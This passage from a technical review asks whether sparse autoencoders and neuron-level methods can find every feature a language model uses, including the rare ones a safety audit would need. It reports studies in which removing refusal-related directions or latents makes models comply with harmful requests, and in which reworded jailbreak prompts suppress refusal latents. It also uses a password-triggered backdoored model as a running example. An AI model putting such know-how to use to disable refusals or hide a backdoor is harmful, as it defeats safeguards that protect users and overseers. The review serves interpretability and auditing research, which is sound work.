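Curved arrangements such as the loop of weekdays, which researchers call feature manifolds, could also take latents away from rarer features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* extends its simple model to this case. Let Lᵢ(n) be the average loss on feature i when the SAE gives it n latents. The SAE then has to choose the numbers n₁, n₂, … to minimise

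p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

with N latents in total. For a feature that is simply present or absent, the loss drops with the first latent and further latents are useless. For a curve, the loss may continue to fall as each latent covers a shorter stretch.

Suppose an SAE already has 999 latents for a curve that is present in one activation in ten, and one more would lower the loss on those activations by only 0.0001. The average loss would fall by 0.00001. A first latent for a feature present in one activation in a million would lower the average loss by at most 0.000001, so the SAE reaches a lower loss by using the extra latent for the curve.

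The paper assumes that the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α) and that the loss on each feature falls as n^−β, where n is the number of latents used for it. A large α means that frequencies drop quickly from common to rare features, and a small β means that extra latents on a curve stay useful for longer. If β is larger than α, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to N, the total number of latents. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so ten times as many latents find only about five times as many features.

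In a simulation with α = 0.5, the most common feature was a curve and every other feature was either present or absent. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents used about 97 million of them on the curve and found only 3 million features.

Whether this happens in real models depends on the shape of their curves. When SAEs were trained on artificial hollow spheres, adding latents kept reducing the loss, up to at least 10,000 latents for the higher-dimensional spheres. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature could be present more or less strongly, the SAEs stopped benefiting after about two latents per dimension, so a loop in a plane would need only about four. The paper describes this case as more realistic and as probably the strongest argument against the pessimistic scenario. It also reports a check of public SAEs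 for Google's Gemma 2. If thousands of latents shared one curve, many would point in almost the same direction as a neighbour, but few did.

Bhalla and colleagues' later results suggest that SAEs do waste some latents. The SAEs they studied divided parts of a curve more finely than necessary and covered other parts with several redundant latents. Nobody has measured how many rare features this displaces.

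Curved structure in the activations may also leave an error that adding latents cannot remove. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) analysed 844 public SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Six layers had SAEs of enough different sizes to estimate the error that would remain however many latents were added. This remaining error varied with the geometry of the activations, as expected if a few straight directions were approximating a curved surface.

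### When the training text differs from deployment

All of these frequencies depend on the text used to train the SAE. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept's frequency in that text or in the model's training data determines if it gets a latent, because the two were very similar. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* varied the SAE's training text but kept the model the same.

The researchers trained two SAEs on a Qwen chat model with 500 million parameters. Both had 32,768 latents, the same settings and 400 million training tokens. They trained one on the Pile, a large collection of general text, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. They then tested whether each SAE could represent the model's refusal direction, which is the difference between its average activation after harmful instructions and after harmless ones. Earlier work had shown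 that removing this direction stops a model from refusing.

A single latent from the chat SAE reconstructed the refusal direction at least as well as 32 latents from the general-text SAE. The general-text latent closest to this direction seemed to represent harm in general, and often activated on words such as "bomb". The closest chat latent activated mainly at the end of a harmful request, just before the model refuses. On 100 harmful instructions, removing the chat latent's direction suppressed refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction, and clearly better than removing the general-text latent.

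Standard measures of quality gave little sign that the general-text SAE lacked a clean latent for one of the model's main safety behaviours. On chat data, it explained 75% of the variance in the activations, compared with 81% for the chat SAE. The researchers suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for an SAE with only 32,768 latents to learn one for them.

They also trained two SAEs on the base version of the model, which had not been trained to chat. The base-model SAE trained on chat text represented the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on general text, so the training text mattered more here than the model version. The study used one small model and trained only one SAE for each combination of text and model version, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

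SAEs can still find some concepts when their training data differs from the data they are applied to. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs without images or conversations in Claude's chat format, yet found latents that responded to both. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained an SAE on GPT-4o's base model with ordinary pre-training documents, then applied it to conversations with later, post-trained versions. It still yielded features that control emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to do one narrow thing badly starts to misbehave more broadly. This SAE had 2.1 million latents, about 64 times as many as the Qwen SAEs, and was trained on 136 billion tokens, 340 times as many. A larger dictionary may capture concepts that are too rare for a smaller one to learn.

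A dictionary deserves less confidence on inputs that are less like its training text. Dorrell finds that real SAEs satisfy the conditions for an optimal dictionary on their training data but increasingly violate them on more distant data. Training on text unfamiliar to the model can also add false entries to the dictionary. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) argues that SAEs trained this way learn patterns of the dataset instead of the model, and proposes training them on text that the model generates itself. That would not help an SAE capture a backdoor whose password the model never writes.

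### Dictionaries for a chosen domain

If SAEs leave out concepts that are rare in general text, researchers can train them on text in which those concepts are common. According to *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Bricken and colleagues (2024) added synthetic text about biological weapons to an SAE's training data and reported that it learned more latents on that subject.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) developed a general method for training such specialised SAEs in *Decoding Dark Matter*. They start with an ordinary SAE and a small set of example texts, search a large corpus for similar passages, and continue training the SAE on those passages. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens of examples to find 13.9 million tokens of related web text. They then checked which words the latents promote in the model's output. The specialised SAE covered a substantially higher share of rare physics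 words than an SAE trained further on the whole corpus.

They also changed the training objective. Instead of minimising the average loss over a batch of N examples, they minimise

(1/t) ln[(e^(tL₁) + e^(tL₂) + … + e^(tL_N))/N]

where L₁ to L_N are the losses on the individual examples. When t is close to zero, this is the ordinary average, and when t is very large, it approaches the largest single loss. Suppose 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one rare example has a loss of 5. The average is 1.04, so the rare example barely matters. With t = 10, the new objective is about 4.5, and the SAE can lower it substantially only by reconstructing the rare example better. This increased the share of rare words that the latents covered, but the latents became broader and gave less precise control over individual concepts.

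Muhamed and colleagues tested SAEs on a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. Removing gender-related latents raised its accuracy on the worst-affected group from 24.4% to 76.0% with a general SAE, and to 88.5% with a specialised SAE built from five example biographies. This advantage almost disappeared when they retrained the classifier afterwards, with accuracy reaching 89.0% for the general SAE and 89.5% for the specialised one. They also used balanced data to choose how many latents to remove, and an auditor might not have such data.

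Training an existing SAE further on a narrow domain can make it worse at reconstructing general text. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) leave the first SAE unchanged and train a second, with 1,024 latents, to predict the first one's reconstruction errors on text from the chosen domain. For a Qwen model, adding the two outputs raised explained variance from 57% to 72% on chemistry, from 46% to 73% on Russian and from 69% to 77% on United Nations debates. Explained variance on general text changed by less than 1%. When they retrained the whole SAE on the debates, it explained 85% of the variance there, but explained variance on general text fell from 72% to 52%. Explained variance does not measure how many rare concepts gained a latent, although the new latents were less similar to existing ones than those added by other methods.

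Both methods require someone to choose the domain. An auditor can do this for biological weapons or refusals, because they already know that these matter and can collect examples. But Muhamed and colleagues caution that an SAE trained on unrepresentative examples can miss relevant concepts, and an auditor who doesn't suspect a behaviour has no examples of it. For the model that writes insecure code when it sees a secret password, extra SAE training on text about computer security could produce many new latents for vulnerabilities but none for the password.

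## Can a dictionary be shown to contain every feature?

Nobody has a full list of a language model's features, so researchers also test SAEs on artificial activations built from features they chose. They can then calculate recall directly.

### Tests with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them to make each artificial activation. They then trained SAEs of four designs on these activations. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents per activation. These numbers matched the data exactly, but a researcher working on a real model would know neither.

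In one setting, every feature was equally common, and three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents across a batch of activations, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The reconstruction can still be fairly accurate because, with 3,200 directions in only 100 dimensions, many different sets of 20 directions add up to nearly the same activation.

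The remaining design, TopK, found 99.9% of the features. It keeps exactly the 20 most active latents for each activation, and Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this stricter rule leaves less room for alternative solutions. Knowing the right number of latents to keep also helps. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) cites a synthetic experiment with 128 features in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 latents per activation, but 23.4% when it kept 50.

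Korznikov and colleagues also tried a more realistic setting, in which the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

Explained variance barely drops when an SAE misses rare features, because they contribute little to it. The feature frequencies in this setting were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the rarer half of the features accounted for about 0.7% of all occurrences. An SAE could miss all 1,600 of them and still explain 99% of the variance.

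In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and most belong to hierarchies, in which a feature like "golden retriever" can occur only when "dog" does. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, because real dictionaries probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

The benchmark pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and reports the average

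(|cos(w₁, d₁)| + |cos(w₂, d₂)| + … + |cos(wₘ, dₘ)|)/m

where each w is a latent's direction, d is the direction of the feature paired with it, and m is the smaller of the number of latents and the number of features. Here m is 4,096. An SAE could therefore get a perfect score of 1 while missing 12,288 of the 16,384 features, a recall of 25%. Trained SAEs don't reach 1 either. In Chanin (2026), *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 35 SAEs of five designs scored between 0.56 and 0.79.

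Reconstruction quality was an unreliable guide to how well an SAE matched the true features. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, matched the true features best despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time to reduce the remaining error, reconstructed best but matched poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance but matched the true features less well.

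The activations contained the information that the SAEs failed to isolate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the correct labels to train a simple classifier for each of the 4,096 most common features. The classifiers' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.97, compared with about 0.88 for the latents of the best SAE. An auditor who can label examples of a concept may therefore detect it better with a classifier than with a dictionary. The benchmark is less informative about very rare concepts, since even its rarest features have a base frequency of about one activation in 2,000. The concepts that the largest Claude dictionary tended to miss were thousands of times rarer.

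Researchers usually judge SAEs for real models by indirect scores, and Chanin used the synthetic data to check some of these. One test dictionary consisted of the 4,096 most common true features, with exactly the right activations. It ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on Spurious Correlation Removal, which measures how well deleting latents removes a classifier's bias. Sparse probing, which measures how well a few latents predict a concept, followed the matching score reasonably well. But with 16 latents per feature, its accuracy was above 99% for almost every SAE, so it could hardly distinguish a good dictionary from a mediocre one.

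Korznikov and colleagues found a similar problem in real models. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 while freezing parts of them at random values, or allowing the latents' directions to move only a little from a random start. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for sparse probing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. The version with movable directions is weaker evidence of the problem, because its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was initially at right angles. Still, a dictionary can score well on these measures without having learned its directions freely from the model.

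Although a large reconstruction error shows that a dictionary fails to capture something in the activations, a small average error is very weak evidence of high recall, especially for rare features.

### When do the activations determine the features?

Even unlimited data might not be enough to determine the features. If two features always occur together with equal strength, the activations contain only their sum, and no method can separate them. Features are identifiable if only one set of features could have produced the data, apart from harmless differences such as their order.

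Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, study when this holds. They write each of N activations as

x = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

where the v's are the directions of n features in d dimensions and the h's are strengths of zero or more. They treat two solutions as equivalent if the directions differ only in order or length, or if one solution splits a feature into several. In this sense, they prove that the features are identifiable, up to a small error, if few features are active at once, any two rarely occur together, their directions are nearly perpendicular, and each is strong enough when it occurs. The condition on directions is called incoherence.

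Even when the data determine the features, training could fail to find them. Chen and colleagues therefore also propose a training algorithm, Group Bias Adaptation (GBA), and prove that a simplified version recovers every feature. Whether a latent activates depends partly on its bias, a number added to its input. GBA lowers the bias of latents that activate more often than a target frequency and raises the bias of those that almost never activate. It divides the latents into groups with different targets, so that some can specialise in common features and others in rarer ones.

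The simplified version has a single target frequency p and keeps the bias fixed. The proof assumes random feature directions with normally distributed entries, a large enough dictionary and features of roughly similar frequency. Under these conditions, after a fixed number of training steps, every feature very probably has a latent pointing in almost the same direction. The target must satisfy

1/n ≪ p ≪ min(n^(−(1+h²)/2), d/n)

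where ≪ means "much smaller than" and h is larger when the strengths of the active features vary more. Each feature's frequency f is about 1/n in this model, so p must be above f but below roughly √f, or below d × f if that is smaller. For a feature present in one activation in a million, the target should be between one in a million and one in 1,000, assuming that the model has at least 1,000 dimensions and h is close to zero.

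Chen and colleagues used ten targets, from one in 10 down to one in 1,000, in their experiments on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The rarest concepts that the largest Claude dictionary tended to cover have a frequency of about one in 12 million, for which the formula requires a target below one in 3,500. With the targets used on Qwen, the theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that GBA would recover such concepts, although it doesn't prove that GBA would miss them. In the 128-feature experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, GBA recovered every feature when its targets covered the full range of frequencies, but only 3.9%, or about five features, when they did not.

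The proof also requires a far larger dictionary than those used in practice. If each activation contains three equally strong features and p is 0.01, the formula gives about a million latents per feature. Chen and colleagues' simulations succeeded with at most three per feature, probably because latents in a real SAE affect one another, which the proof does not account for. Once one latent has learned a feature, training pushes the others less strongly to learn it too.

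Most of the main assumptions are hard to check on a language model.

| Assumption | In symbols or words | Can we check it on a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | At most s features are active at once, with s fixed as n grows | Only indirectly, since active latents may not match active features |
| Rare co-occurrence | For any features i and j, the share of i's occurrences that include j is ≪ 1/√n | Yes for known concepts, and many fail |
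| Incoherence | cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) ≈ 0 whenever i ≠ j | Only between learned latents |
| Similar frequencies | No feature is much rarer than the most common one | Roughly, and word frequencies suggest that it is false |
| Enough samples | N ≥ n, and each feature occurs in enough of the samples | We know N but not n |
| Suitable target | p lies in the range above | We choose p but do not know n or h |

The condition on co-occurrence fails most clearly. With a million features, 1/√n is 0.001, so the condition requires "dog" to be present in far fewer than one in 1,000 occurrences of "spaniel", but it is present in all of them. The condition also matters in practice. In a simulation with 256 features, where 1/√n is about 6%, recovery dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached that level. Unequal frequencies also reduced recovery. When half the features were less than 0.3 times as common as the rest,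 the version with one target recovered far fewer of them, while GBA still recovered quite a few when they were less than 0.1 times as common.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, show how an SAE can misread features when several are active. If three features lie at 120 degrees to each other in a plane, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the readings along their directions are 0.3, 0 and −0.3. The SAE replaces the negative reading with zero, so only the first feature remains, at less than half its true strength. The paper proves that this dictionary, which contains all three directions, minimises the reconstruction error in its model. An auditor could therefore have a complete dictionary and still see an inactive latent for a feature that is present.

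The proof of full recovery applies only to extremely sparse features, where an activation with any active feature almost always has just one. By comparison, Templeton and colleagues' SAEs averaged up to about 300 active latents per token. The proof also uses a simplified SAE without biases and assumes that all features are at least 90 degrees apart. In 100 dimensions, at most 200 directions can meet this condition, so the 3,200 features in Korznikov and colleagues' test could not. A language model probably does not meet the conditions under which these theorems show that recovery is possible.

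### Optimal dictionaries with missing features

Dorrell makes no assumptions about how the activations arose and asks what must be true of any dictionary that minimises the loss. An optimal dictionary of limited size can leave a feature out entirely. The omission is stable if the feature varies widely enough while each existing latent is inactive, because changing those latents to capture it would add more to the sparsity penalty than it would remove from the error. However, if "dog" has a latent and "spaniel" does not, the optimal "dog" latent must absorb part of the spaniel direction. A dictionary can therefore pass these tests of optimality and still miss features, including ones unrelated to anything it contains.

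Dorrell also derives a test of whether adding latents could help. Suppose the loss on one activation is its squared error plus 2λ times the total strength of its latents, whose directions all have length 1. If the error vector has length r, a new latent pointing along it with strength t changes the loss by

(r − t)² + 2λt − r² = t² − 2t(r − λ)

For small t, this is negative only if r is larger than λ. So if no activation has an error longer than λ, no new latent can lower the loss. If the dictionary is also locally optimal, no dictionary of any size has a lower loss.

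Researchers can compute this test on a real model. One advantage over explained variance is that it measures the largest error instead of the average, so a dictionary fails if it reconstructs even one activation badly. But that activation has to be in the sample, and the test can miss a feature too weak to produce an error longer than λ.

A dictionary can also pass the test without its latents corresponding to features. The sparsity penalty is lower when one latent points directly at an activation than when several combine to represent it, just as it is lower for one "blue square" latent than for separate colour and shape latents. With enough latents, an optimal dictionary can therefore have a separate one for every activation in the training data. Such a dictionary would leave almost no error, but it would be closer to a copy of the data than to a list of concepts.

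### What agreement between training runs can show

Without a list of true features, researchers can still train an SAE twice and compare the results. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call SAEs identifiable if two trained independently on unlimited data would have nearly the same latents, with nearly the same strengths on each activation, apart from differences in order and sign. They describe identifiability as a prerequisite for finding the true features, since two runs that disagree cannot both have found them.

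Nelson and colleagues prove that even identical dictionaries can produce different strengths. A dictionary with latents for "blue", "square" and "blue square" can describe a blue square in two ways, with either two active latents or one. To rule out such ambiguity, they use the condition

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

where z is a list of strengths, D is the dictionary and Dz is the vector they produce together. When δ is small, the vector has nearly the same length as the list. The blue square example violates this condition because strengths of 1 for "blue", 1 for "square" and −√2 for "blue square" cancel to zero.

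The classical version of this condition covers every combination of latents up to a certain size. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 10¹⁶¹ combinations of 50, so nobody can check them all. Nelson and colleagues require the condition only for latents that are active in one or both of any two observed activations, which makes it easy to measure on a trained SAE. Their proof also requires accurate reconstruction, dense sampling and enough variety in which latents occur together. They report that two modified versions of TopK were more stable and had lower reconstruction error than the standard design. The proof's conditions mostly concern latents that the dictionary already has. A missing feature affects them only through the reconstruction error, and a rare feature adds little to that error.

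Chen and colleagues also used agreement between training runs as a substitute for ground truth. Across three runs of an SAE with about 66,000 latents, GBA's latents recurred more consistently than TopK's. An older method with a sparsity penalty was more consistent than GBA in three of four comparisons. To limit the influence of rarely active latents, they included only the top 0.3% or 0.05% of latents (about 200 or 33), ranked by measures of how strongly they activate. This is reasonable for comparing training methods, but it provides almost no evidence about coverage of rare features.

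Other comparisons suggest much less agreement. According to Chanin, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found that only about 30% of features recur when training is repeated with a different random seed. One might try to estimate the total number of features from this overlap, as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

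As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose two runs each find 10,000 features and share 3,000. The second run found 30% of the first run's features. If it found 30% of all features too, the total is

10,000 × 10,000 / 3,000 ≈ 33,000

The two runs together found 17,000 different features, so about 16,000 would be missing from both.

This calculation, called capture-recapture, assumes that every feature is equally easy to find. Let qᵢ be the probability that a run finds feature i. If the runs are otherwise independent, each finds q₁ + q₂ + … features on average, and they share q₁² + q₂² + …. The estimate is then approximately

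(q₁ + q₂ + …)² / (q₁² + q₂² + …)

This estimate equals the number of features only if all the q's are equal, and otherwise it is too low. Suppose there are 33,000 common features, each with a 30% chance of being found, and a million rare ones, each with a one in 10,000 chance. Each run would still find about 10,000 features and share about 3,000 with the other. The estimate would be about 34,000, while the true number is just over a million. As with missing mass, the rare features barely affect the estimate, even when there are many of them.

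The estimate can also be too high. If one run has latents for "blue" and "square" and another has a single latent for "blue square", the overlap falls even though neither run has found a new feature. The estimate also depends on how similar two latents must be to count as the same. If a stricter cutoff halves the overlap to 1,500, the estimate doubles to 67,000. The calculation therefore doesn't give a reliable upper bound or, with real latents, a reliable lower bound.

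More agreement between runs would not necessarily mean better coverage, because every run minimises the same loss and so tends to favour the same common features. In Korznikov and colleagues' setting with unequal feature frequencies, two SAEs could find the same 250 of the most common features. Capture-recapture would then estimate a total of 250, even though both SAEs had missed another 2,950.

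## If every part of a model could be listed, could the list be read?

A dictionary leaves gaps because it only approximates the activations. Some other ways of dividing a model leave nothing out, because the parts add up to the model exactly.

### Lists that add up to the whole model

The simplest such list consists of the neurons, which belong to a part of each layer called the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each neuron computes a number a, its activation, and multiplies it by a fixed vector w. The output of an MLP with n neurons is

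a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

with no error, and we know n. Attention heads do the rest of the model's computation, so they need a list of their own.

Parameter decomposition divides up the model's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term uvᵀ measures how far the input points along v and writes a proportional amount along u. There can be more terms than W has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition. The remainder Δ is whatever the other terms leave over, so the sum is exact for any choice of u's and v's. Exactness alone therefore doesn't make the list useful. If every u were zero, Δ would equal W, and the list would be complete but its only entry would be unreadable.

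Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) relies on training to make the parts useful. It estimates how important each part is on each input, penalises having many important parts, and requires that the unimportant ones can be removed, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output. To test this, VPD searches for the most damaging combination. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, a predecessor from 2025, tried random combinations, which can easily miss a damaging one. If the output changes only when 20 particular parts are all missing, a test that removes each part with probability one half will remove all 20 about once in a million attempts.

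Even this stricter condition does not expose every backup. If either of two parts can do a job alone, VPD can list both but mark one as important and the other as unimportant, and every removal that the condition allows will still preserve the output.

VPD's predecessors had not been scaled to a full language model. Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to one with four layers and 67 million parameters. According to *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), VPD's parts are uninterpretable in larger models. VPD's training, like an SAE's, averages over sampled inputs, so a mechanism that the model almost never uses may not get its own part. The mechanism's weights would still be in the sum, but they might be in Δ or mixed into parts that mostly do something else.

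Researchers can also make a dictionary complete by adding its errors to the list. An attribution graph traces how latents influence one another and the output on a single prompt. The latents often come from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. The graph includes whatever the latents fail to reproduce as an error term. If latents contribute 7 points to the model's score for "Paris" and error terms contribute 3, we know that 30% of the score is unexplained, but not which concepts are responsible. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) calls such terms uninterpretable. An error term also describes only one prompt, so a component that is inactive on that prompt adds nothing to it.

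### The 2026 case for reading neurons

Much of the field gave up on interpreting individual neurons because they seemed to respond to unrelated things. Arora and colleagues revisited the idea with a grammar task, in which Llama 3.1 8B has to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They ranked neurons by a gradient-based estimate of their effect and kept the top ones as a circuit. To test the circuit, they set all other MLP neurons to their average activations and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. They also did the reverse, setting the circuit's neurons to their averages and leaving the rest unchanged.

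With about 200 neurons, the circuit preserved nearly all of the preference, and the rest of the model preserved nearly none. Circuits built from SAE latents had to be about the same size. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they measured the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of the neurons' activations, which made the circuits about 100 times larger. These results are strong evidence that neurons are a reasonable unit for studying a known behaviour. But the researchers chose the behaviour, supplied 300 training pairs for each version of the task, and averaged the scores over the 40 held-out pairs.

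Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He argues that much of the apparent mixing of concepts within a neuron comes from the neuron extending one concept as it learns. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

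Cammarata cautions that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also activates weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. The unexplained share could also matter more to an auditor than its size suggests. In a model with a million neurons, 2–4% of the poles would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. They removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model, and its average prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied. Given a description, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would activate on a passage, when the alternative was random text.

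In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to the model's running vector. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other about who wrote one of the Gospels. In both cases, the neuron adds "John".

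*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) offers a possible explanation. Linsefors expects models to compress features into the running vector that connects the layers, where space is scarce, but not into the neurons, where interference would do too much harm. In support, she notes that VPD found fewer live parts in the MLPs than there are neurons.

### How many neurons does a model need?

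A sparse computation can still use many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from 14,000 to 286,000. So although a circuit of 200 neurons can explain the choice between "is" and "are", the whole computation on a token is still too long to read.

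The model that Tigges and colleagues tested is also a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons. They left untouched one group that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai included that group, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai also found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router sorted tokens, but they had not yet run this check on the model from the Goodfire study.

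For a safety audit, averaging the loss is a bigger problem than the count. If removing the weak activations doubled the loss on one passage in 10,000 and changed nothing elsewhere, the average loss would rise by about 0.01%. A rise of 2.9% could easily include several such failures, so the test cannot show that the removed activations are unimportant in rare cases.

Other critics doubt that being able to read a model's neurons means understanding the model. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, whose work on rare outputs appeared earlier, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. His figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because researchers could know what most neurons respond to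 without knowing how they combine to produce an answer.

### From a part to its function

A complete list of a model's neurons and their weights would determine each neuron's activation on any input, even one that nobody has tried. But researchers can't usually read a neuron's function from its weights, so they infer it from the texts on which they have seen it activate.

Superposition is one reason the weights can mislead, as Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. It can produce large weights between features that never interact on real text, and these weights do nothing useful. Turner and colleagues call them interference weights, and hope that identifying and removing them will reveal the circuits the model actually learned.

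Discarding every connection that is inactive on a test sample would make ordinary behaviour easier to read. But in the model that writes insecure code when it sees a secret password, the connection from the password to the code would also be inactive on ordinary text, so an auditor would discard the backdoor with the rest.

A neuron with a known function can also have a second one that nobody has noticed. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that activates for Colorado and, rarely, for tornadoes. If a second function accounts for one in 1,000 of a neuron's activations, a random sample of 100 activations has a 90% chance of missing it. The list would then include the neuron with a sensible description that omits part of what it does.

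The choice of texts therefore matters even when the list of parts is complete. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what texts the Goodfire researchers used and suggests testing their descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns the model has to learn within the prompt. These are reasonable tests, since auditors most need the descriptions to work on unfamiliar text.

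Reading parts one by one also misses functions that depend on several of them. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. A harmful behaviour could likewise depend on several neurons that each look harmless. A million neurons form about 500 billion pairs, so an auditor cannot read every combination.

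### Reading a sample of the list

People read too slowly to check every latent one by one. Suppose an auditor has a dictionary with 12 million alive latents, like the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, and reads 200,000 of them at random. At one minute each, this would take over a year and a half of full-time work. The auditor would have read only one latent in 60, and would have about a 98% chance of missing a single target latent.

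The chance is better if any of several latents would reveal the problem. If there are 50, the auditor misses all of them with probability

(59/60)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.43

To lower this to 5%, the auditor would have to read about 700,000 latents. For a single target, the same assurance requires reading 95% of the list, or 11.4 million latents. These figures also assume that the auditor recognises a relevant latent on sight.

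Auditors therefore usually read the most promising entries first or group similar ones together instead of reading at random. Both shortcuts can make rare components easier to miss.

### Ranking and inactive safety features

Suppose one latent activates on a tenth of prompts with strength 1, and another on one prompt in 10,000 with strength 50. Their average activations are 0.1 and 0.005, so a ranking by average puts the common latent first. A ranking by maximum strength reverses the order, but it also promotes every latent that activated strongly once for no meaningful reason.

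Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, ran into problems with two ways of ranking transcoder latents when they searched for ones that help a model refuse harmful requests. Ranking by frequency selected general-purpose latents that were active on both harmful and harmless prompts. Ranking by strength selected latents with extreme activations on only one or two prompts.

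They were especially interested in latents that are inactive but might have mattered. On any given prompt, about 99% of latents are inactive and contribute nothing to an attribution graph. Some are unrelated to the prompt, while others respond to it but are held below their threshold by other active latents. If the prompt pushes a latent up by 5 and other latents push it down by 6, its activation is zero, and the graph does not distinguish it from an irrelevant latent.

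To find such latents without testing hundreds of thousands, Swain and Dutta first selected 50 candidates that were more active on refused prompts than on harmless ones. They did this for each of five models with up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers then set each candidate to zero on refused prompts where it was active. This turned a statistically significant share of refusals into compliance for 78% to 100% of the candidates, depending on the model. The share reached 82.5% for one latent.

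The researchers also compared refused requests with reworded versions that got past the model's safeguards. On the reworded versions, the suppression acting on the highest-scoring latents was two to four times as strong, and those latents' activations fell by up to 80%. When the researchers kept the prompt the same and strengthened the suppressing latents, the model complied more often. The same intervention for random latents had no such effect. An auditor who looked only at what was active during a successful attack could miss part of the reason it worked.

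However, Swain and Dutta could find these latents only because they were active on other prompts. The first filter multiplies a latent's average activation by the number of prompts on which it is active, so a latent with strength 1 on 500 refused prompts scores 500, while one with strength 10 on a single prompt scores 10. The filter also requires a minimum number of activations on refused prompts. This sensibly removes latents that were active by chance, but a latent that prevents one rare kind of harm would have the same statistics, and the filter would remove it before anyone tested its effect.

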